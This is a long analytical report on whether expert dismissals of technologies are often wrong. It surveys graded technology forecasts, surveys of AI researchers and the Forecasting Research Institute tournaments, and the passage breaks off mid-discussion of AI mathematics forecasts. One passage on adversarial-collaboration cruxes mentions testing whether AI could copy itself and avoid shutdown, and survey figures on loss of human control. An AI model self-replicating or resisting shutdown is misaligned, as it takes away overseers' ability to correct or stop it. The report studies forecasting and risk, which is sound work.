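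Perpetual motion is the standard example of a correct dismissal. In 1775 the Academy of Sciences in Paris announced that it would stop examining proposals for such machines, some seventy years before physicists established the conservation of energy. American patent examiners do not ordinarily ask inventors for a working model, but they make an exception for perpetual motion. Most educated people know that the machines don't work, but few could name a scientist who said so. Even Bauer, who studies failed inventions, excludes perpetual motion by name, because he limits the subject to inventions that basically worked and reached the market but did not earn back their cost. This limit is sensible in economic history, but it leaves out the cases in which a dismissal was most completely right.

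The famous stories contain other correct dismissals that people overlook. Rutherford's arithmetic was sound, but people remember it because they mistake it for a blunder. The usual retellings leave out George Placzek, who corrected Fermi's group about uranium in ordinary water.

Some dismissals are right for a while. Raytheon, an American arms manufacturer, put the first microwave oven on sale in 1947. It was the size of a refrigerator, cost $2,000 and sold only to a few large kitchens, and the company stopped making it some years later. Bauer calls it a clear failure as of the mid-1950s. Japanese firms later made microwave ovens smaller and cheaper, and from the 1980s they were a mass product. An expert who said in 1955 that families would never cook this way would have seemed right for about 25 years and wrong since, so a tally of dismissals depends on when it is made.

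The error rate of dismissals depends on what counts as one dismissal. Suppose the record contains 20 experts who were wrong about 20 technologies, and 980 perpetual motion machines that examiners rejected one at a time. Counting every rejected machine gives an error rate of 2 percent. Counting them together as one dismissal of one idea gives 20 errors in 21, or 95 percent. Either method is defensible, but the low figure does little to support scepticism about superhuman AI, because it depends entirely on machines that would break a law of physics, and nobody has named a law that superhuman software would break.

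### Coffee, Rutherford and the halibut

Scott Alexander's 2024 essay on Astral Codex Ten examines what people mean when they keep telling him that somebody once feared a thing, such as coffee or overpopulation, that the harm never came, and that AI will therefore be safe too. He looks for a charitable reading and cannot find one. He argues that they can't mean that most technologies turn out well, because they also bring up global cooling, which isn't a technology. They also can't mean that predictions of the end of the world always fail, because overpopulation was never supposed to kill everyone, and mass death on the scale of the Black Death or the Second World War does happen. He compares the reasoning to saying that someone once wrongly denied that halibut are fish, and that AI is therefore a fish.

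But Russell's story about Rutherford, which he had liked, seems to have the same form, so he tries three readings on both.

An example might serve as an *existence proof* that confident people can be wrong. Alexander replies that hearing about a lottery winner gives people no reason to doubt that their own ticket will lose. He thinks an existence proof refutes, at most, someone who claims to be 100 percent certain, and few people claim that.

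Telling one of these stories might be an attempt to trigger a *heuristic* by reminding listeners of the many similar cases they already know. The Rutherford story brings to mind other failed predictions, and the coffee story brings to mind the panics over marijuana and violent video games. But listeners also know opposite cases. People worried too little about tobacco and the painkiller OxyContin, and the experts who ruled out perpetual motion were right. To use the heuristic, one would have to show that one kind of case outnumbers the other. Alexander doubts that anyone has shown this, or perhaps could, and he admits that requiring it would rule out most ordinary argument.

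Or the coffee story might be *evidence*, one small item that should shift opinion a little. Alexander compares this to arguing that Russia will win its war in Ukraine because it has good tanks. A war has perhaps a hundred aspects of that importance, and in a fairly even contest each side will be ahead on some of them. The tanks should move us slightly if the speaker came across the fact by chance, but hardly at all if the speaker went looking for points in Russia's favour. The force of the coffee story likewise depends on how the arguer found it. Alexander ends by saying that he still does not know what people who use the story are thinking.

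A footnote to the essay further weakens the coffee story as an example of a false alarm. Critics feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and from a king's point of view they were right, because people did organise there before the Glorious Revolution in England and the French Revolution.

### How far the conclusion holds

The arithmetic of the 1,000 dismissals supports Alexander on claims about frequency. But he goes too far in adding that even a fairly drawn example would mean little because we already know so much about what is dangerous. How much it means depends on how unsure the reader is about the rate of wrong dismissals. For a reader torn between 2 percent and 50 percent, a randomly drawn dismissal that proved wrong favors the higher rate by 25 to 1. If the reader has already narrowed the rate to between 40 and 60 percent, the same example favors one rate over another by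 at most 1.5 to 1.

His test for the heuristic, whether panics over nothing are more common than failures to worry, also needs a correction. The coffee argument is about how seriously to take an alarm once somebody has raised it, so the relevant figure is the share of past alarms that came true. If 90 out of 100 were false, the next one starts with a 10 percent chance of being true, however many disasters came without warning. Those disasters are a reason to take little comfort when nobody raises an alarm, but people have already raised alarms about AI.

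The existence proof is stronger than he allows, and it gives Russell his best defence. Picking examples can't create wrong dismissals that never happened. If there were at most 1,000 comparable dismissals and ten were definitely wrong, the error rate is at least 1 percent, however hard the ten were to find. If the chance of error were one in a thousand, a search would find ten only about once in ten million tries. So the list does rule out a rate of one in a thousand, even though it can't be used to distinguish 2 percent from 50 percent. The lottery is different because it sells millions of tickets, far more than the number of dismissals eminent scientists have made.

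Alexander is right that few people say they are 100 percent certain, but a person who refuses to spend an hour on a risk because some professor has ruled it out is acting as if they were. A floor on the chance that the professor is wrong is enough to answer them. But ten errors among 100,000 comparable dismissals would give a floor of only 0.01 percent, and invented quotations, such as Watson's remark about five computers, do not count as errors. Even a floor of 1 percent is far from showing that superhuman AI is likely, and it concerns only whether such AI is feasible.

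Examples can also show how an error comes about, even if they were selected. Newcomb assumed that a large flying machine would have to be a scaled-up small one. Readers can check whether a present-day dismissal of superhuman AI assumes something similar, for instance that future systems will be larger copies of current ones. If it does, the dismissal has a weak point, regardless of how often past dismissals were right.

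A lower bound on the share of false alarms doesn't help the coffee argument. Ten false alarms in a thousand prove that at least 1 percent of alarms are false, which nobody disputes. The argument works best as a reply to people who say that so much fear must have something behind it. One example is enough to show that baseless fear can spread widely, although coffee is a poor one, given the revolutions.

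A more ambitious defence is that the story stands for a psychological claim, that people overrate the dangers of new things. This may well be true. But Alexander points out that one can just as easily propose the opposite bias, that people ignore problems that are frightening or expensive to fix, and finding out which is stronger again requires knowing how often alarms come true. Memory is a worse guide here than it is for dismissals, because it is unclear which outcomes it favours. People remember silly panics and ignored warnings but forget dull false alarms, and nobody would survive to report an alarm about human extinction that came true. Estimating how often alarms come true requires collecting them without regard to how they turned out.

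## Technology forecasts graded after the fact

Some forecasters wrote down lists of predictions. The failed predictions stay on these lists, so a researcher who grades one decades later sees the forgotten failures along with the famous successes.

The two relevant error rates are the *surprise rate*, which is the share of doubted technologies that arrive anyway, and the *disappointment rate*, which is the share of expected technologies that fail to arrive on time.

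surprise rate = doubted technologies that arrived ÷ all doubted technologies

disappointment rate = expected technologies that did not arrive on time ÷ all expected technologies

Newcomb's flying machine adds to the surprise rate, which is the share of doubted technologies that arrive by the forecast date. The water jets at the Hansa colliery add to the disappointment rate, which is the share of expected technologies that don't. Neither rate determines the other. Suppose a committee expects 100 technologies by a certain year and doubts 100 others. If 60 of the expected ones and 5 of the doubted ones arrive by then, the disappointment rate is 40 percent and the surprise rate is 5 percent. The argument from failed dismissals depends on the surprise rate, but nearly all the graded lists measure the disappointment rate.

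### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

The best-known list of technology forecasts is in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. It names one hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely before the century ended. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Richard Albright (2002) had eight experts from industry and universities grade every item on a five-point scale. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 meant a good one that had come true, a 3 meant "not yet", and a 4 or 5 meant that the forecast was wrong or absurd. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower, and about 45 percent were.

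If seven judges gave an item a 2 and the eighth gave it a 3, the average was 2.125 and the item failed his test. Some of the 55 percent may therefore be technologies that most of the panel thought had arrived.

Kahn and Wiener had expected to do far better, writing that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on the list. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) rejects a milder reading, on which they meant only that most items had a good chance, because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener called these even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which covers probabilities from about 17 to 83 percent. The hundred "very likely" items must therefore each have had a probability above 83 percent. On Muehlhauser's reading, Kahn and Wiener expected at least 83 successes and got about 45.

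The four forecasts with the best grades were cheap worldwide communication, the widespread use of computers in business, satellite broadcasts straight to homes, and many uses for lasers. Among the worst were human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives, and inexpensive defence against ballistic missiles. About 80 percent of the forecasts in computing and communication came true, compared with fewer than half in all the other fields combined. Albright attributes the difference to the costs of computing and communication, which were already falling steadily in 1967, so a forecaster only had to assume that they would keep falling.

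### Why the hit rates run from 10 to 76 percent

Other researchers have reported much better and much worse results, and a good part of the difference comes from how they defined a correct forecast.

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) evaluates 81 forecasts about the year 2020 from five publications of the 1990s. Ten senior US Army scientists graded the forecasts on a scale from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true"), and each forecast received four to ten grades. A forecast counted as entirely true if anyone in a developed country had built and tested a working system, sold one, or put one into use, even experimentally. The average grade was 0.76.

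The same list produces higher figures under looser definitions of success. Kott and Perconti get 81 percent by counting forecasts that were at least half true, and 89 percent by counting forecasts that pointed to a line of research still active and promising. Under the second definition, a weapon that does not exist can count as a success. They restated their findings for NATO in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), putting the accuracy at "76% or better".

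Their sample is also more exposed to selection bias than Albright's. They chose the five publications in hindsight, through a literature search with stated rules, and left out statements too vague to grade. One of the five is a 1991 adventure novel whose accuracy they call uncanny, and a novel that got everything wrong would have been harder to find.

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, used a much stricter test. The event had to happen within 30 percent of the forecast's time span on either side of the predicted year, so an event forecast in 1990 for 2010 had to happen between 2004 and 2016. By this test, 38 to 39 percent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 percent of those eleven or more years ahead did. If the event in the example had happened ten years early, the forecast would have failed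 this test but passed Kott and Perconti's.

Fye and colleagues looked at nine features of a forecast that might affect its accuracy, and only the time span and the method made a statistically significant difference. Quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were best at predicting when something would happen. Forecasts from experts had the highest share of predicted events that happened at all.

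Japan has the longest series of such forecasts. About every five years since 1970, its government has asked experts when hundreds of possible developments will happen, looking up to thirty years ahead. *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (Institute for Future Engineering, 2011) reports how the forecasts in the first five surveys had turned out about twenty years after each. Graders judged 28 percent of the topics in the first survey fully realised, and the share fell with every survey, to 10 percent for the fifth. About 70 percent of the topics across all five surveys were at least partly realised. The fully realised share may have fallen because the organisers chose harder topics or because the graders grew stricter, but the percentages alone aren't enough to tell which.

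Sales are another possible measure of a forecast's success. Between 2001 and 2005, *MIT Technology Review* named forty technologies that it said would "soon have a profound impact on the economy". Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, looked up each technology's sales, mostly for 2015. He dropped seven as too vague to match with a market. Of the other 33, four had sales above $10 billion and fourteen had sales below $100 million.

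| Forecasts | What counted as a hit | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 innovations, 1967 list, graded by Albright | Average grade of "good prediction" or better | About 45% |
| 81 military technologies, graded for Kott and Perconti | A working system somewhere by 2020 | 76% |
| Forecasts 11 or more years ahead, graded by Fye and colleagues | Arrival close to the predicted year | 14% |
| First five Japanese surveys, reported by the Institute for Future Engineering | Fully realised after about 20 years | 10–28% |
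| The same surveys | At least partly realised | About 70% |
| 33 "breakthroughs", graded by Funk | Sales above $10 billion | 12% |

The grades also depend on when the grading is done. Funk put natural language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots, in the group with sales of $1 billion to $5 billion, and he excluded "universal translation". Anyone repeating his exercise now would have to grade both differently.

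### Where forecasters expect too much

Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to overestimate how long a technology would take as to underestimate it. The direction of the error seems to depend on the kind of technology and on what the forecaster is asked to predict.

Forecasters are most optimistic about devices that have to do something difficult in the physical world. Hibernation and missile defence are examples from Kahn and Wiener's list. In the military forecasts, the average grade was 0.87 for technologies that gather, process or disrupt information and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour. Kott and Perconti calculated that a gap this large would rarely arise by chance. In medicine, a group of cardiologists predicted in 2000 that replacement hearts, mechanical or from pigs, would be commonplace by 2009, and that heart replacement would be the most common open-chest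 operation by 2024.

Some expected technologies fail because a rival does the job first. In 2026, HSE University in Moscow published a study of 167 transport topics from the Japanese surveys of 1992, 1997 and 2001. Alexey Sukharev, a co-author, suggests that experts often get medium-term forecasts wrong because they can't tell which of several similar solutions, such as battery cars and hydrogen cars, will win commercially. A forecaster who expected hydrogen cars was wrong about the device but roughly right that clean cars would be developed. Such a forecast is still counted as a failure in the disappointment rate, which therefore overstates how often experts misjudge what technology will be able to do.

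### Where forecasters expect too little

Forecasts of the cost of mass-produced energy technology have mostly been too pessimistic. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared experts' cost forecasts for six energy technologies with the costs observed in 2019. They also calculated what two simple formulas would have predicted from the data available when the experts made their forecasts.

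Wright's law ties cost to experience. If *x* is the total number of units ever made, the cost of a unit is

C(x) = C(1) × x^(−b)

where *b* measures how fast producers learn. Every doubling of *x* cuts the cost by the same percentage. With *b* at 0.32 the cut is about 20 percent, and after ten doublings a unit costs about 11 percent of what it did at the start. The other formula, which Meng and colleagues call Moore's law, ties cost to time and assumes a fixed percentage fall every year.

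Meng and colleagues found that the formulas' ranges contained the observed 2019 cost more often than the experts' ranges did, and that the formulas' middle estimates were closer to it. But every method, including the formulas, underestimated progress in almost all of the six technologies.

Forecasts of wind power costs have also been too pessimistic. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that experts surveyed in 2020 expected costs in 2050 to be about half what experts had predicted in 2015, largely because costs had fallen so fast over those five years. *Clean technology cost projections* (2025) still describes many projections as too pessimistic, especially for solar panels and batteries.

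Experts may underestimate cost declines partly for social reasons. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that they "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they forecast an 80 percent fall in ten years, even though the cost of solar power has already fallen that fast. Experts may also be answering the wrong question. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method that Sievert and colleagues published in 2024, in which experts rate how complex a technology is and how much each installation needs customising, instead of estimating costs. The researchers then convert the ratings into a learning rate using the record of other technologies. For onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, the resulting ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100 percent. The method combines an inside view of a design with an outside view of how fast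 similar designs got cheaper.

The pattern may not extend far beyond energy. Laura Diaz Anadon, who co-wrote the 2021 comparison, warned in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that the comparison covers one period and a group of technologies whose costs are correlated. It also needed observed costs for 2019, so it left out any technology that nobody had built by then.

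Misjudging a technology's cost is different from wrongly dismissing the technology, and nobody in these surveys doubted that solar panels could exist. But cost does affect whether AGI is feasible, because AGI by definition has to be about as cheap as a human worker. A machine that did a clerk's work for a thousand times the clerk's wage wouldn't qualify. Forecasters who underestimate how fast computing costs will fall, as the energy experts did with energy costs, could therefore put the date of AGI too late.

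### Vague wording, missing probabilities and lenient graders

Muehlhauser, who works for the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, wanted to know how far to trust forecasts of ten or more years. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he reviewed the gradings by Albright, Fye and colleagues, and Kott and Perconti, among others, and commissioned a new one from the researchers behind the 2013 study. He concluded that it is difficult to learn much of value from any of them.

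Many old forecasts are too vague to grade. One from 1964 was that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count, or one that beat people at chess. A chess computer had beaten the world champion by 1997, so a grader could mark the forecast correct or absurd, depending on how strictly they read it. By contrast, a 1972 forecast that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000 is precise, and it was a little too high.

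Forecasters also rarely stated probabilities. Suppose half of a person's predictions come true. That is an excellent record if the person gave each one a 50 percent chance and a terrible one if the person was 90 percent sure. Kott and Perconti made this worse by rewriting "it is possible, if research succeeds, that X will be available" as "X will be available", which makes the forecasters look more confident than they were.

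A hit rate is also of little use unless we know how hard the forecasts were. Anyone can score 100 percent by predicting that the world will have more than five billion people in ten years. Muehlhauser would like to compare each set of forecasts with a simple baseline, such as a poll of educated people taken at the same time or an extrapolation of the trend, but few people collected one. Meng and colleagues are an exception, and their formulas predicted more accurately than the experts did.

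Graders also have a lot of discretion. According to the futurist Andy Hines, the inventor Ray Kurzweil judged 78 percent of his own predictions exactly right and only 3 percent wrong. The software engineer Dan Luu, who graded a number of futurists, put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7 percent. The two may not have counted the same predictions, but a 71-point gap is hard to explain unless they used very different standards. The Army scientists were judging the progress of Army technology, so they had some reason to grade generously.

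### What the lists can say about doubted technologies

Vague forecasts and lenient grading make the disappointment rate uncertain. The surprise rate has a more basic problem, which is that people who compile forecasts mostly write down what they expect. Kahn and Wiener, for example, did not also list innovations they thought impossible.

Forecasters can leave a technology off a list without doubting it. Funk found eight technologies with sales above $10 billion that *Technology Review* never named, including smartphones ($400 billion) and cloud computing ($175 billion). The editors overlooked these technologies or found them less exciting than ones they chose, such as nanowires, but did not declare them impossible. Kott and Perconti did not count missed technologies, and they call this a profound limitation of their study and of most others like it.

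A few sets of forecasts include doubts. Kahn and Wiener's 25 "less likely" innovations would be useful, but Albright graded only their list of 100, and the 25 were given odds of up to 83 percent, which hardly amounts to doubt. Michael O'Hanlon, one of the five military forecasters, predicted that laser weapons, electromagnetic guns and battery-driven battlefield vehicles would not be available by 2020. Kott and Perconti included these predictions in their averages but did not report a separate rate for them. Other forecasters on their list predicted an airborne laser that could shoot down aircraft and an electromagnetic gun on a gunship. At most one side of each disagreement could be right, which helps explain why the category containing them averaged only 0.50.

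Kott and Perconti also summarise a small study of mental health care. In 1981 its forecasters predicted that nine developments would occur and nine would not, and thirty years later five of the eighteen predictions had proved wrong. From that total alone, the surprise rate could be anywhere from zero to 56 percent, depending on how many of the five errors were developments the forecasters had ruled out.

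The most useful set of graded forecasts is medical. In 2001 a research team assembled panels of clinicians and scientists, who estimated the probability that each of 17 possible innovations would be in widespread use within twenty years. Shekelle and Goldman (2018), in *Development of a Group Judgment Process for Forecasts of Health Care Innovations*, had new panels, which included some of the original members, grade the forecasts in 2017 and 2018. They report that 15 of the 17 were close to correct or at least pointed in the right direction. That count measures the accuracy of the forecasts rather than how many innovations arrived. A forecast that gave a treatment a 40 percent chance could earn the top grade because the treatment had not arrived.

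The panels gave 12 of the 17 innovations a probability below 50 percent, and these count as doubted. The grades and comments show clearly that nine of them had not come into widespread use: all five for Alzheimer's disease and four for heart disease. The other three were graded "directionally correct", which leaves unclear whether they arrived. So between 0 and 3 of the 12 arrived, a surprise rate of 0 to 25 percent. The panels' probabilities for the 12 add up to about 3 expected arrivals, so their doubts were either about right or not strong enough.

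If experts' doubts were wrong half the time, as in the pessimistic case among the 1,000 dismissals, the chance of three or fewer of the twelve arriving would be only about 7 percent. But this calculation assumes the twelve outcomes are independent, and several of the Alzheimer's treatments rested on the same theory of the disease. Surprises are also probably rarer in medicine than in software, because a drug has to pass through years of trials.

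The panels also missed three innovations that arrived, including a way to replace a heart valve through a catheter. Shekelle and Goldman suspect this happened because the heart panel had no specialist in catheter procedures and the Alzheimer's panel had no expert in imaging. If the missed innovations are counted as doubted, the surprise rate could be as high as 6 in 15, or 40 percent.

Few of the panels' doubts were as strong as the famous dismissals. The panels gave only three innovations a chance of 10 percent or less: animal organ transplants, new blood vessels grown as a substitute for surgery, and a laser treatment that burns channels into the heart muscle. Doctors were enthusiastic about the last two, but none of the three was in wide use when the graders met. Three correct dismissals are too few to estimate how often such dismissals are wrong. Even if half of them were, all three would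 be right one time in eight.

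## The record of forecasts about AI

The graded lists mix AI with hydrogen cars and heart valves, but AI also has about seventy years of its own forecasts, which have been wrong in both directions. Until about 2020, the people who built AI mostly promised too much too soon. Since 2022, most forecasters, including AI researchers, have underestimated what the software could do, although promises about its use on roads and in workplaces have often been premature.

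### Early promises and early dismissals

In November 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, gave a talk he had written with Allen Newell. They predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". A computer beat the champion in 1997, thirty years late. The theorem came in 1996 at the earliest, when a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s. Someone with a stricter standard for "important" would date the theorem to the 2020s.

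In a 1965 book on automation, Simon predicted machines "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". Neither prediction came true in time. Others in the field were less optimistic. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) describes a poll that the British researcher Donald Michie published in 1973, in which most respondents put something like human-level AI fifty or more years away. Their forecast has held up well but is rarely quoted.

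The early sceptics mostly attacked a method, as Rutherford had. In a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared AI researchers to alchemists, who mistook a few early successes for progress towards gold. He argued that human skill does not consist of rules that a programmer could write down. Two years later he lost a chess game to a program called Mac Hack. People still tell the story to mock him, although his report had only described how badly the programs of 1965 played. Dreyfus was roughly right about the obstacle, since AI made its largest advances after researchers turned from hand-written rules to systems that learn from examples. He was less right about the limits of computers in general, which can now do much of what his 1972 book, *What Computers Can't Do*, said they could not.

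The mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI research for Britain's Science Research Council in a 1973 report. He wrote that no part of the field had produced "the major impact that was then promised", and he blamed the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of cases a program must examine multiplies with every step. A chess player has around 35 legal moves at each turn, so a program that checks every line of play ten turns deep must examine 35¹⁰ lines, or nearly three million billion. His assessment was fair for the programs he had seen. His report also made slow progress more likely, because the British government then cut its support for AI research at most universities.

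In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. They reported that more than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the time of writing, and that experts' predictions looked just like those of laypeople. In 2016 Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, traced the finding about laypeople to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

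Repeatedly forecasting AGI within twenty years can be a smaller error than it sounds. Suppose someone in 1960 gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within twenty years, and would have given the same odds in 1980 and 2000 if it had not yet arrived. That forecaster gave a one-in-eight chance to sixty years without AGI, so its absence counts against them by a factor of eight compared with someone who was sure it would not arrive before 2020. Simon did much worse because he gave a deadline without odds.

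### Surveys of AI researchers

Collections like Armstrong and Sotala's consist of predictions that people chose to make in public. Surveys avoid some of this selection bias by asking many researchers the same question. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom reported the results of polling several groups in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

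Grace began a larger series with a 2016 survey, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, she has led four rounds, the latest in 2024. The main question is when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone uses them for it. This is a higher bar than AGI, which only has to match people, and only at mental work. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. Another team ran a similar survey in 2019, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022).

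| Survey | Asked in | Even odds of AI doing every task | Even odds of AI doing every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | 2040–2050 | – |
| *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* | 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| *Forecasting AI Progress* | 2019 | 2060 | – |
| Grace and colleagues | 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Definitions differ between teams, so the most consistent comparison is within Grace's series. In her surveys, the forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then another thirteen years earlier in the fourteen months that included the release of ChatGPT. Forecasts for narrower tasks, by contrast, had been moving later. In the 2025 journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared 18 specific tasks covered in all three rounds and found that researchers in 2022 and 2023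 gave later dates than those in 2016 for 15 of them. So as recently as 2022, AI researchers mostly thought their colleagues' earlier short-range forecasts were too optimistic.

The last two columns of the table describe nearly the same event, since a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, yet the two dates for 2023 are about seventy years apart. The answers also depended on the form of the question. Researchers who named the year by which they saw a 50 percent chance of machines that could do every task put it 17 years away, while the probabilities that others gave for fixed years implied 34. A forecast that doubles when the question is asked differently can't be a precise measure of what researchers know. Only 15 percent of the people invited took part, and researchers who are hopeful about their field may be more likely to answer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting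 and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises this problem about expert surveys in general.

In the same surveys, respondents' estimates of the danger barely changed. In 2022 the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and the mean was 15.7 percent. In 2023 the median was still 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent, although the expected date of human-level AI had moved thirteen years earlier. Respondents seem to have treated timing and danger as separate questions, or thought that an earlier arrival does not make disaster more likely.

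Their estimates of risk are even less reliable than their estimates of dates. Grace and colleagues asked another random group of respondents about extinction or disempowerment caused by *human inability to control* advanced AI. The median answer was 10 percent, twice the figure for all causes connected with AI, although loss of control is only one of those causes. In a related study that they cite, college graduates' estimates of AI's existential risk differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on whether the researchers first showed them examples of very unlikely events.

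### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, tried to get more careful answers from 169 people. About half were experts on subjects such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. The rest were *superforecasters*, people with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts, mostly on geopolitics. The institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages over four months. Participants forecast alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally with access to another team's reasoning. They could earn rewards for accuracy and for written reasons that improved other people's forecasts. Because some questions would not be settled until 2100, the organisers scored distant questions partly by how well participants predicted one another's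 answers.

Participants still disagreed about AI after the discussions. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert 3 percent. For a catastrophe, defined by the organisers as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 2.13 and 12 percent. Participants were much closer on near-term progress, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, though AI experts expected most milestones somewhat earlier.

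By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Four of these concerned AI. Three were scores on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding long texts). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened:

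| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off. Each row favours the experts' view by between 2 and 4 to 1. If the rows were independent, the four together would favour it by about 65 to 1. But they are far from independent, because one wave of better language models produced all four results, so the combined evidence is probably much closer to that of a single row.

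The Institute found no support for a version of the argument that AI must be dangerous because the group that understood it better thought it more dangerous. It compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants did not give consistently higher or lower estimates than the least accurate quarter.

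This is the best direct evidence on whether skill at the feasibility question carries over to the danger question, but the Institute measured accuracy over all 38 questions, including those on bioweapons, nuclear weapons and renewable energy. It did not report whether the people who were most accurate about AI rated AI's risk differently. The pooled score could therefore hide a real link between accuracy about AI and views of its risk. However, there were only four AI questions, and all four resolved toward fast progress, so a separate test would mostly have picked out the people who expected fast progress.

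The other results also make the AI experts' advantage less impressive. Energy experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual figure was $7.50. For machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, the experts' median forecast was about sixty times the actual amount and the superforecasters' about thirty times. In both AI and energy, the specialists expected more of their technology than the generalists did, which made their forecasts more accurate in AI but less accurate in energy. Over all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did worse than both a formula that extended the current trend and one that assumed no change.

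### Why the two sides stayed apart

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a more intensive study with eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven who were not. The worried participants were domain experts recommended by the funder's staff and the effective altruism community, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks they read, wrote and argued, with the median sceptic spending 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports little change in their forecasts. The median worried participant's estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the median sceptic's rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. By the Institute's tests, misunderstanding did not explain the lasting disagreement, since each group could summarise the other's arguments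 well.

The two groups disagreed mainly about how dangerous powerful AI would be, since both thought it would probably be built. The median sceptic put the chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains by 2100 at 90 percent, and the median worried participant put it at 88 percent. Dividing each group's final risk estimate by its figure gives a rough estimate of the chance of catastrophe if such AI is built. This is about 23 percent for the worried group and 0.13 percent for the sceptics, a roughly 170-fold difference.

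The groups did disagree about the feasibility of more advanced AI, and expected very different waits between AI that matches people at most work and AI that far exceeds them at everything. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force determining the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Their forecasts were closer when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of terrible outcomes, with the worried group at 40 percent and the sceptics at 30.

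Participants spent much of their time looking for *cruxes*, questions due to be answered by 2030 whose answers would bring the two sides closer together. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Even that question would be expected to close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between the two sides. Progress on most ordinary capabilities did not work well as a crux, so the sceptics could be wrong about test scores and still keep most of their view about catastrophe.

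The disagreement rested on two reference classes. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. In eight weeks of discussion, the participants found nothing that established which class AI belonged to.

### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics provides the clearest test of recent forecasts, because researchers had predicted dates for specific achievements. In the 2023 survey, Grace's respondents gave AI an even chance of proving theorems fit for the top mathematics journals within 22 years, and of solving a long-standing open problem within 27 years, by 2050. Their example was the seven Millennium Prize problems, which carry a million-dollar prize each. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that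 the median was later, at about 2054, in the December 2024 round of over 1,000 researchers.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 percent or more, and another quarter put it at 30 percent or less.

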